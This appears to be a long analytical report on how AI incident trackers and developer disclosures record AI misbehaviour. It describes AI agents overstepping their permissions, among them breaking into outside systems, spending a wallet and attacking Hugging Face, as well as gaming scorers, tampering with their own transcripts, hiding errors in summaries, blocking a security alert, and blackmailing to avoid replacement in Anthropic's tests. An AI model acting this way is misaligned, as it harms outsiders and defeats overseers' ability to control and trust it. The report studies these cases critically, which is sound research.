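### From three million posts to 698 incidents

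Shaffer Shane and colleagues applied the method to posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026:

1. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained an image or a link to a shared chat, and used a word suggesting either scheming or alarm. The search terms ranged from "goal drift" to "yikes". This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones. Its instructions were to keep a post when in doubt, and 183,420 remained.
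3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post with its images and gave it a score from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. A program merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents. In the most widely shared case, 112 posts described an agent that deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop.

The instructions for the third step require the model to choose the lower score when uncertain, treat an invented fact as an ordinary error unless there is evidence that it served a goal, and exclude jokes, role-play and behaviour that the user deliberately provoked.

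| Score | Evidence required | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, with a mundane explanation less plausible than a scheming-related one, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
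| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

Almost three-quarters of the incidents only just qualified. The scale also combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so a score of 5 can mean either strong evidence of minor behaviour or weak evidence of serious behaviour.

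Humans reviewed only a small part of the coding. Two experts scored 52 posts to test the candidate models, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus slightly better than they agreed with each other. The researchers also read the highest-scoring incidents and those showing behaviour of particular interest. Probably no human has read most of the 516 incidents at the threshold. The method also calls for manual inspection of every group of three or more merged posts, but the paper's software list gives Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for "manual review", so a model may have done some of this inspection.

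The observatory does not always merge posts about the same incident. It counts five posts about the coding agent Replit as five incidents, but the researchers describe two of them as later reports of incidents already on the list, a database deletion and a wiped codebase, and a third as a round-up of several agents' failures. The database deletion apparently dates from July 2025, three months before the collection began. A few such errors hardly affect a total of 698, but they show that the observatory dates incidents by when people post about them.

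### Three entries

In August 2026 the observatory recorded a case from Australia. A gym member's personal agent, built on the open-source framework OpenClaw, removed another member from the waiting list for a popular morning class to get its user a place. The user did not know. The agent later wrote an apology but could not put the other member back on the list.

If these facts are right, the behaviour was directed at an outcome, probably one the user wanted, but the agent used means he had not approved. This makes it one of the ambiguous cases in which a system pursues a human's goal badly. The agent acted without telling the user, which is different from hiding the action from him, so there is little sign of covertness. A coder would also want to know what the user had asked for, and whether the agent meant to remove a rival or pressed the wrong button while trying to move its user up the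 list. The booking software also apparently let one customer's agent remove another customer, which is a failure of deployment.

The only incident scored 8 began when an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used code library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains it, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Its owner later released the agent's standing instructions, which did not explicitly tell it to do anything like this.

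This is good evidence that an agent took several steps nobody had requested. But it published its attack in a public blog post, which was not covert, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues list the case under "strategic misalignment" rather than scheming. It is also unclear whether the agent wrote the post to get its code accepted, as they believe, or was imitating the quarrels common among programmers online. Retellings can also introduce errors. LiFO's *Έρευνα*, a Greek news report on the study, describes the agent as attacking its own user for blocking an action, but Shambaugh was not its user.

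In the third case, Claude was working on a website when it wrote a message in the conversation: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It then deployed the site, deleting files in the process, and when the user objected, attributed the message to him. According to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, CLTR's August report describes similar incidents, including one in which an agent imitated its user's writing style in an instruction to delete a source-code folder.

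Forging a user's consent would be serious evidence of scheming, but a false user message could also be a mistake. A language model works by continuing a text, so if it fails to stop at the end of its own turn, it may write the user's next message too, treat it as real, and later claim by mistake that the user wrote it. To tell the two apart, an investigator could check whether the false messages appear mainly when an agent needs permission. If they appear just as often when it doesn't, forgery is much less likely.

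### What a rising count can mean

The observatory's count has gone up and down sharply:

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October – 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February – 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

By 9 August the total had reached 1,664. IT之家's headline dates all of these to 2026, and Eastern Eye reports more than 1,600 for the year, but the count may have started in October 2025. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* still quoted the August figures in late November.

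A simple formula shows why these numbers are hard to interpret:

reported incidents = N × p × r × d

Here N is the number of sessions with AI systems, p is the share of sessions in which a system misbehaves, r is the share of those cases that a user posts on X with evidence, and d is the share of those posts that the observatory detects. Only p measures how systems behave. If use tripled and users became 60% more likely to post, the count would rise almost fivefold even if p stayed the same.

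All of these factors may have changed during the first five months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list releases in that period, including OpenClaw and several models for coding agents, so N probably rose, and people gave the systems longer tasks with more chances to go wrong. Press attention raises r because users learn that odd actions are worth reporting. Greater willingness to admit mishaps in public also raises it. For example, a developer who has lost a folder may be less embarrassed to post about it after a hundred others have shared the story of the deleted emails.

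The researchers tried to rule out some of these explanations. Between the first and last months, incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Using a regression on the daily counts, the researchers estimated that incidents grew about 47% a month, or roughly 27% a month after controlling for the volume of both kinds of post.

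This makes it unlikely that people were simply talking more about bad AI. But it doesn't show that systems were behaving worse, because neither control measures how many agents were running. A programmer who switches from a chatbot to an agent with access to his files runs new risks even if he posts about AI no more than before. The researchers accept this and list wider use, more capable models and changes in reporting as possible causes.

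The later figures are a further reason for caution. News reports in August led with the near-doubling from June to July, but June's count was unusually low. The daily rate had peaked at 10.5 in March, and the August figure was only about 8% higher. Agents are unlikely to have misbehaved half as often in June as in March and then twice as often again in July, so something other than their behaviour can evidently halve or double the count within a few months.

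A change in the mix of incidents may be more informative than the total. Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that a growing share of incidents are in the most serious levels, particularly for deception, although most still cause no great harm. Wider use alone would raise minor and serious cases together and leave that share unchanged. But the share may also have grown because people became bored of posting about small lapses.

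To measure p, researchers would need to know how many times a system could have schemed and did not. The number of users is too crude a measure, since most sessions give the system no restriction to get round. A better denominator would be the number of sessions in which an agent met a block, such as a denied permission or an order to stop, counted separately for each model. Developers' logs could supply that number and show how often the agent tried to get past the block. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report side effects of medicines. The comparison is apt because such reports can reveal a problem, but to learn how common it is, a regulator must also know how many people took the drug.

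Other databases can omit even these qualifications. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) groups more than 300 July incidents into one entry and cites "multiple realized harms" to explain its label.

### Anecdotes and generous readings

Critics of laboratory research on scheming had already objected to relying on striking examples. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), for example, compares that research with the search for language in apes. As Shaffer Shane and colleagues summarise the criticism, experimenters have tended to collect anecdotes instead of testing hypotheses, and some have built scenarios that encourage models to act unethically. Such an experiment may show that a model can scheme when prompted to, but not that it tends to scheme.

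Shaffer Shane and colleagues largely accept these points and offer the observatory as part of the answer. Their cases come from ordinary use, not from scenarios that experimenters wrote to test the system. An agent getting round a block during routine work is at least some evidence of a tendency to do so. The cases can also suggest hypotheses for controlled experiments. For example, one screenshot appears to show a model passing scrambled text to the second model that summarises its reasoning for the user. Researchers could test whether this happens under other conditions.

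This answers the complaint about artificial scenarios better than the complaint about anecdotes. Each entry is a story that someone chose to post because it was startling, and collecting hundreds of them does not remove that selection. An observer who wrote down only the apt signs an ape made would also collect what looked like strong evidence of language.

The researchers also apply some codes generously. Under "power seeking", they list an agent that recommended a software design in which it would remain the central coordinator. When the user challenged it, the agent "admitted" to a "control bias". A model inclined to agree with its user might well give that answer to a leading question, whatever the reason for its recommendation. The researchers urge similar caution about a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect the process that produced the behaviour, and they place more trust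 in actions that anyone can observe.

### Whether the categories keep to behaviour

CLTR defends its coding by saying it records evidence of scheming-related behaviour and does not claim to know a system's motive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that it is difficult to determine conclusively whether scheming took place in any single incident. They also concede that limited capability may better explain many of the worst losses, including deleted databases.

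The categories follow this only partly. "The agent changed its own permissions from read to write" describes behaviour that someone can confirm from a log, but "goal guarding", an attempt to preserve one's current goal, describes a purpose. The researchers found no explicit case of goal guarding, yet they list two entries under that heading and suggest that coding assistants may have an implicit goal to write code. One of the two, in which a system found another way to delete files after being blocked, also appears under plain "misalignment", so the same behaviour is interpreted in two ways.

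The threshold raises a bigger difficulty, because it requires the observatory to infer causes. To score 5, a post must make a scheming-related explanation more plausible than a mundane one, and the language model that judges this usually has only a screenshot and the user's comments. The rule is still sensible, because without it the observatory would fill up with reports of ordinary bugs.

The rule does not always work, either. One of the 698 incidents involves Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A user asked it to clear the cache, and it ran a deletion command on his whole D: drive instead of one project folder, destroying years of photographs and client work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the tool "misinterpreted" the instruction, which makes this a capability failure, and nothing in their account suggests concealment.

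CLTR could fix much of this with data it already has. For every post, the scoring model rates misalignment and covertness separately, and records whether the post includes written reasoning and whether the case looks like a mundane error. Counts broken down by these fields would show how many incidents met both parts of the definition of scheming, and how many of those depended on a model's account of itself. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, which evaluates frontier models, already scores 44 cases separately for overreach and deception. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, grades incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face on a scale of levels.

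Transcripts give the observatory evidence that a news database rarely has. Suppose the owner of the accounting firm posted a screenshot of the empty folder and the agent's message that there were no errors. All four explanations would still be possible, and under the rubric the post should score no more than 4. If he added a log in which the agent searched for records of its forbidden actions, deleted the folder that held them and then reported a routine clean-up, the post could reasonably score 7 or 8. But a firm that handles confidential accounts is unlikely to publish such a log on X.

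## Causes in training and the case for developers' own reports

The best transcripts in the Loss of Control Observatory show what an agent did step by step, but they can't show how training produced an agent that would do it. Some researchers and developers conclude that this information has to come from the companies that train the models, or from investigators to whom those companies give access.

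### What outsiders can rule out

Suppose a coding agent that should repair a program instead disables the tests the program keeps failing. A reporter would see the same disabled tests whether the cause was the reward, the training tasks or the training data, but each cause has a different remedy. The developer may have rewarded the agent whenever no test failed, so that disabling a test earned the same reward as a repair. The remedy would then be a better reward. Or the reward may have been sound, but the failing tests in the training tasks happened to be obsolete, and the agent learned to remove any test that fails. It would then have needed more varied tasks. The model may also have picked up the habit from programmers whose code was in its training data, in which case it needed different data.

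Bayes' rule makes the point more exact. Let A and B be two training histories and E the published evidence:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The left side is how much more likely A is than B after someone has read the evidence. If both histories would have led to the same published evidence, the last fraction is 1, and reading that evidence does not change the odds. More articles about the same disabled tests would not help distinguish A from B. A company's statement that its agent "misunderstood" helps only if the company would have said something else if the cause had been different.

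OpenAI warns in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) that a model sometimes optimises for the wrong objective even though its final output looks correct. Writing about its scheming research, OpenAI adds that training against scheming may remove it or may only teach the model to hide it better, and that the two results look the same from outside.

Other evidence can distinguish between some of these explanations. Here is roughly how that would work for the invented accounting firm whose agent deleted 400 client files.

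| Evidence | What it could rule out | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Log of commands | A faulty command, if the agent listed the folder's contents and then deleted exactly that folder | Why it chose the folder |
| Written reasoning | Ignorance of the forbidden logs, if the agent mentioned them before the deletion | Whether the stated reason was the real one |
| Repeated runs | A one-off slip, if most runs end the same way | Whether an aim or a gap in knowledge is responsible |
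| Altered conditions | A misread request, if the agent still deletes files it has clear orders to keep; an aim of hiding the logs, if it deletes the folder just as often when the logs are elsewhere | How the model came to behave this way |
| Access to training | A rewarded shortcut, if the behaviour persists after the developer retrains the model without that reward | Causes that the developer did not vary |

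The firm itself may hold the first two kinds of evidence. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a transcript as containing the instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the results. Anyone with the same model and a copy of the files could repeat the task and change the conditions. A determined journalist could therefore learn a lot about what caused a failure, and the claim that press reports can't establish causes is too strong if it covers every level of cause. The claim is much more accurate for causes in training, which only the developer can inspect or repeat.

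### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a procedure for reporting misalignment, along with six cases, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Before then, it tended to combine several findings in one report or include them in a new model's documentation. The new procedure is voluntary and separate from the framework in which OpenAI (2026) responds to legal requirements in California and the EU.

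Any employee can flag a case. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate it further. Investigators ask what happened, what remains unknown, whether the case affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

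- OpenAI aims to publish a case that needs little more investigation within six business days.
- It allows 12 business days if a case needs a minor investigation.
- It sets no deadline for complex cases, which may involve notifying other organisations.

Each report OpenAI publishes covers what happened, any harm and how the company discovered the behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The report need not establish a cause, because OpenAI wants to publish even when it has not yet explained or fixed the behaviour. This is a sensible way to publish quickly, but a database that copied these reports would have to leave many cause fields blank.

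Gulf News summarises the definition of misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Like the Observatory's definition, it is broad enough to include a faulty command.

### Two of the first six cases

Both cases involve the summaries that a model writes when a task requires more text than the model can handle at once. It then continues from the summary, so whatever it writes there works as an instruction to itself.

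On 18 July an unreleased model from the Astra family began inserting instructions unrelated to its task into its summaries. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. One contained an instruction for the next instance to ignore the developer's messages. Another included the line "You do not answer to corporations or governments" and is quoted at length in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

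The report offers only limited support for reading this as a machine declaring independence. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI called the behaviour extremely rare, likened the text to a jailbreak (a prompt that people write to make a chatbot ignore its rules) and saw no obvious reward advantage that would explain it. The model may have reproduced jailbreaks from its training data. To find out whether the notes served an aim, an investigator would compare what the model did after reading them with what it did after reading ordinary summaries.

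The other case began during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that could not find some historical figures proposed inventing plausible ones and telling the user only if he asked. Another noticed that the versions of its sources did not match their labels, and told its continuation not to mention this. In this case the notes clearly served to make the work look better than it was. A grader that rewarded answers that looked complete could have taught the model to do this, though that is a guess.

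OpenAI also gave a rate, which the Observatory can't do. It detected such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored in training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. Because both figures are shares of monitored summaries, wider use can't explain the eightfold difference. Astra may conceal less, or it may word its concealment in ways the monitor misses. To find out which, OpenAI would have to look for the concealed mistakes directly, for example by checking a random sample of Astra's answers against their sources.

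### The four cases disclosed in October

In October OpenAI added four cases, all from internal training and testing in June. The table combines the accounts in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, UA.News' *OpenAI reports four cases of models bypassing restrictions* and Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*.

| Task | What the model did without permission | What the records added |
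|---|---|---|
| Find hospital-bed statistics on a government website | Got round a refusal of access and downloaded 24 years of data | Its reasoning asked several times whether this was ethical |
| Find five figures on a public research dashboard | Entered the organisation's internal systems and took 147,451 rows of non-public data | It did not tell the evaluators, and all five of its answers were wrong |
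| Update a cryptocurrency application | Spent funds from a wallet that nobody had given it | It questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" |
| Look up public trade statistics with restricted web access | Used outside services to get round the restriction | It kept developing its method after finding another way to answer, and even after the task was over |

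The dashboard case would look like a capability failure from the output alone, since all five of the model's answers were wrong. The logs show that the same model was very good at gaining access it wasn't supposed to have.

In the trade statistics case, the model kept using a workaround that broke a rule after the task no longer required it. A model that breaks a rule to finish a task may have no further aim, but continuing afterward suggests that training had made the workaround, or persistence itself, something the model pursued for its own sake. The model could also have failed to notice that it had finished. An investigator could check by telling it plainly that the task was complete and seeing whether it stopped.

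OpenAI rated the hospital and dashboard cases "critical". Both involved access to an outside organisation's non-public data, while the wallet held test tokens with no real value. The rating therefore seems to depend on what a model reached or damaged rather than on what it was trying to do. OpenAI also uses a top-priority class called P0, and Mediafax reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring treats agents' unauthorised uploads of files to public sites as serious enough for that class. A researcher using these ratings to find the clearest cases of misalignment could miss the trade statistics case.

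The wallet case also shows how details change in retelling. Forlini describes an unauthorised purchase with someone else's cryptocurrency but does not mention that the tokens were worthless. A coder who read only her article would probably have recorded a financial loss.

Even full logs can leave it unclear why a model acted as it did. TRT Haber's *OpenAI’ın yapay zekaları kendi güvenlik denetimini devre dışı bıraktı* reports that on 3 October a Sol model was repairing an evaluation system for a user who had told it not to send messages. The model also applied the instruction to monitoring alerts and blocked an automatic warning to the security team. It may have read the instruction too literally or used it as an excuse to block the warning. Rerunning the task without the instruction would help to tell which.

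### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack is the best-documented example of what access adds. OpenAI was testing how well several models, with reduced safeguards, could exploit software flaws. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Errors in the test made many agents' tasks impossible, and those agents began looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

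A developer may hold the decisive evidence for days without looking at it. OpenAI did not know at first that it was responsible for the attack. It noticed suspicious activity about a week later, on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

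Early accounts of the motive were incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for the test's answers. A Hugging Face employee concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The company had its own records of the intrusion, but a victim's records mainly show what an intruder touched rather than why.

METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to the message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They concluded that the main aim of the attack seemed to be to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers.

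Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a general way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it and to reject a shortcut. Information about the scorer might have helped them get past that check, but a stolen answer key would not have. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

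No news article could have included this explanation before the investigation, because it depends on what the agents had already found and what they wrongly expected. The explanation also affects which preventive measures make sense. If the agents had been trying to get answers, better protection for answer keys might have removed the motive. But they were trying to pass impossible tasks under rules they had misunderstood, so it would make more sense to remove broken tasks and reward agents for reporting that a task can't be done.

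Still, the July press coverage had the broad category right, because breaking into a company to steal answers and breaking in to deceive a scorer are both reward hacking. A coder who had read only that coverage could have chosen the correct general label but been wrong about the aim.

The transcripts also provide evidence for two tests that coders can seldom apply. In their reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, which is the kind of evidence that Google DeepMind's "knowingly" test requires. The agents also studied how to alter their own transcripts to hide the cheating from the scorer, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Such tampering is covert, so this part of the incident comes closer to scheming than the break-in does. It also means that investigators can't assume every log is accurate.

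Like most incident records, this one lacks independent repeated runs, even though 700 agents attacked. The agents read one another's messages and handed out assignments, so their decisions were not independent. At least one agent refused to take part after judging the plan malicious. To learn how often the model would attack by itself, researchers would have to run it many times without the message board.

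The public account of the training comes mainly from OpenAI. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traced the behaviour to its research environment in May and called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* quotes the four patterns of misalignment that the company named, including reward hacking and persistence on seemingly impossible tasks. The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers pretraining, in which a model first learns from large amounts of data, and reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape its behaviour. Forlini quotes a more specific hypothesis from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks that scoring programs in earlier training had rewarded cheating they did not detect.

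METR could not check this account, because its brief left out the earlier incidents from training and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The explanation of where the agents' immediate motive came from therefore lacks independent support, although the finding about the motive itself has it.

### Who chooses what to publish

Developers can leave embarrassing incidents out of their own reports. OpenAI left out what it calls the wiki incident, in which its agents used a long-dormant German wiki as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts and rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised a disclosure framework, only after these findings.

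The framework lets OpenAI choose which incidents to disclose. It gives priority to new mechanisms, significant changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). A familiar kind of reward hacking might therefore never be reported, even if it happened every day. OpenAI cautions that the reports don't show how often misalignment occurs. The reports are also slow to appear. Most of the 19 incidents OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October were from May or June.

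Defenders can reply that selective reports, like the Observatory's posts, can reveal a problem even if they don't show how common it is, and that a company has little reason to invent a case of its own model hiding mistakes. But readers may treat a missing category as reassurance. The wiki researchers show that outsiders can sometimes catch an omission, though only because the agents wrote to a public site. Those edits could show what the agents posted, but not what training had rewarded.

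Outside investigators are the more general answer, and the Hugging Face inquiry shows both their value and their limits. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, could redact non-public information and allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI also invited the team back twice and provided more data after they pointed out gaps. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what its report notes. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free computing credits.

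Investigators also face a less obvious pressure because they want to be invited again. METR acknowledges that it was aware it might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its substantive claims. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one reader called for the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes, which would remove the need for an invitation. The present arrangement is much better than a company's word alone, but it falls well short of the aviation model that inspired incident databases.

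### From stated reasons to training

The Observatory's researchers urge caution about a model's written reasoning, and the same caution applies to a developer's logs. The Decoder reports that a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models' stated reasoning sometimes did not match their actions. In the wallet case, the agent may have acted because of the argument about abandoned funds, or it may have used the argument to justify something it was going to do anyway.

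OpenAI's partial answer is to avoid training the reasoning directly. If a developer penalised every suspicious thought, a model could learn to write innocent ones and behave as before. *OpenAI’s myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, an essay critical of the company, quotes its earlier statement that a model must be free to express its thoughts "in unaltered form" for monitoring to work. Avoiding this training removes one reason for the written reasoning to be misleading, but doesn't make it a complete record.

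Agents' actions are a better check on METR's account of their motive than what they wrote about the scorer. Hundreds of them spent days on projects to deceive it, which would have made little sense if they had needed only the answers. Researchers could also test the account safely in a sealed copy of the environment by giving agents credible information that nobody will check their methods. If the account is right, the agents should submit their answers and stop investigating the scorer. If they carry on, the stated motive is probably wrong or incomplete.

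Tracing a motive to its cause in training is harder, even for the developer. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that each additional layer of training makes it harder to identify exactly why a model behaves as it does. OpenAI had all its own records and still found no clear reward-based explanation for the 27 strange summaries.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal to address this gap. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones to find the underlying motives and how training and deployment produced them. Ideally, outsiders would do this work or at least review it.

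Some of the evidence could be gathered without retraining a model. In the hospital-bed case, an automated grader marked the model's answers correct or incorrect but did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. OpenAI could compare the marks from runs in which the model broke in with those from runs in which it stopped at the refusal. If breaking in earned higher marks and those marks fed back into training, investigators would have direct evidence that training was rewarding the behaviour.

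## Whether laboratory tests count as incidents

Researchers get some of their best evidence about why AI systems misbehave from tests, because they keep complete logs of each test and can run the same task again. But most tests harm nobody, and incident databases exist mainly to record harm. Database operators therefore have to decide whether a test counts as an incident if a model behaved badly in a made-up situation.

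Atherton and McGregor presume that two kinds of test result are not incidents for the AIID. One is a benchmark failure, model error or hallucination that stays inside testing and has no consequential use. The other is a proof-of-concept security demonstration that causes no harm through exploitation and no credible near harm outside the test. Editors can override either presumption if a source documents a specific event that meets the usual requirements on causation and harm. Otherwise the result can at most be classed as an "issue". The OECD's "hazard" category is easier to apply to a test, since it requires only plausible future harm.

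One reason to exclude laboratory tests is that they have no victim. Another is that the experimenter chooses the situation and may adjust it until the model misbehaves. If every such run were recorded as an incident, the count would rise whenever a laboratory ran more tests, and a company that tested thoroughly would look more dangerous than one that hardly tested.

One argument for counting laboratory tests as incidents is that they can answer questions about cause that news reports leave open. Safety-critical industries also study events that come before harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and use "issues" for the conditions that make incidents possible. However, near misses in aviation happen on real flights, as when a crew puts out a cockpit fire. A laboratory test is more like a crash in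 a flight simulator, which is useful to engineers but does not count as a near miss.

### Anthropic's blackmail tests of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic published a safety report on its new model Claude Opus 4. HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025) describes the best-known test in it. The model acted as an assistant at a fictional company, where it could read emails implying that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

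Anthropic reported a blackmail rate of 84% for a version of the scenario in which the replacement was more capable and shared the model's values. The scenario left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. In scenarios with more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

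In a later study by Anthropic, which Willison quotes, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated in its written reasoning that the scenario was real. This weakens the objection that the model was merely playing along with an obvious test. But the finding relies on the model's own statement, and Anthropic also cautioned that its artificial prompts put many important pieces of information right next to each other, which is rare in real inboxes.

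The trackers recorded the tests in different ways. The OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025) combines them with experiments in which OpenAI models ignored shutdown commands. The OECD labels the whole entry a hazard because no harm had yet occurred, which is correct under its definitions. Yet the entry's explanation refers to models "threatening operators", and the entry lists workers as affected and psychological harm among the harm types, even though the engineer in the blackmail test was fictional. A search of the monitor for psychological harm to workers would therefore return this entry alongside entries about real people, unless the search excluded hazards.

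A newer entry, the OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), is a better record of a similar case. It covers simulations in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated and resorted to blackmail under pressure. It is also classified as a hazard, but it lists no harm types or affected stakeholders.

The AIID holds a copy of the HuffPost article as report 5267, but the page does not link it to an incident or label it an issue. The MIT tracker classifies the AIID's incidents, so it would not cover the tests unless an editor created an incident for them. The Loss of Control Observatory excludes behaviour that a user deliberately provoked, so it should exclude these tests too. A researcher looking for the blackmail tests would therefore find them most easily in the OECD monitor, under a label that also covers every other kind of plausible danger.

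### Headlines that read like real events

Recording tests from press reports is difficult partly because headlines have little room to explain that a test was simulated. In The Decoder's headline, Claude Opus 4 "blackmailed an engineer" after learning that it might be replaced. The article makes clear that the threats were part of simulated tests. Fortune (2025) likewise explains near the top of its article that the test was fictional.

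A careful coder who reads the article will not mistake the test for a real incident, but tools that work from headlines or short summaries might. Specialists can also group tests with real incidents. Wei and Heim list demonstrations of blackmail and deception alongside a $25.6 million scam as "high-profile cases of harm" that general-purpose AI has contributed to.

The record of a test should state which parts of it were real. In the blackmail tests, the model and its output were real, but the company, the engineer and the threat of replacement were fictional.

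### Tests that reached real targets

In 2026 several tests affected people and companies outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In six runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

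The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told in the instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and attacked that instead. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data.
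- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. The package ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

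These cases break both conditions of the AIID's exclusion, because the behaviour left the test and had consequences for outsiders.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) case is closer to the boundary between a laboratory test and an incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

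AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, so a database that required harm would leave this case out. The AIID could still accept it as a near miss, because the maintainer who refused the code was independent of the system. A built-in filter would have been part of the system, so AISI made the case more likely to count as an incident by switching the filters off.

| Tests | What the test was for | Did it reach real targets? | Harm | AIID record |
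|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail tests, 2025 | To see whether the model would act harmfully to avoid replacement | No | None | A news report with no linked incident |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, disclosed July 2026 | To measure hacking skill against a fictional target | Yes | Break-ins at three organisations | Three incidents, with a fourth added later |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests, July 2026 | To measure hacking skill on a simulated network | Yes | None found, but at least one near miss | One incident |

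Whether the AIID counts a test as an incident seems to depend on whether the target is real. It has also recorded a test by Trajectory Labs. According to the database, agents given an impossible task probed the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated employees. Epoch reported that the agents had not accessed any confidential information.

### How the trackers coded them

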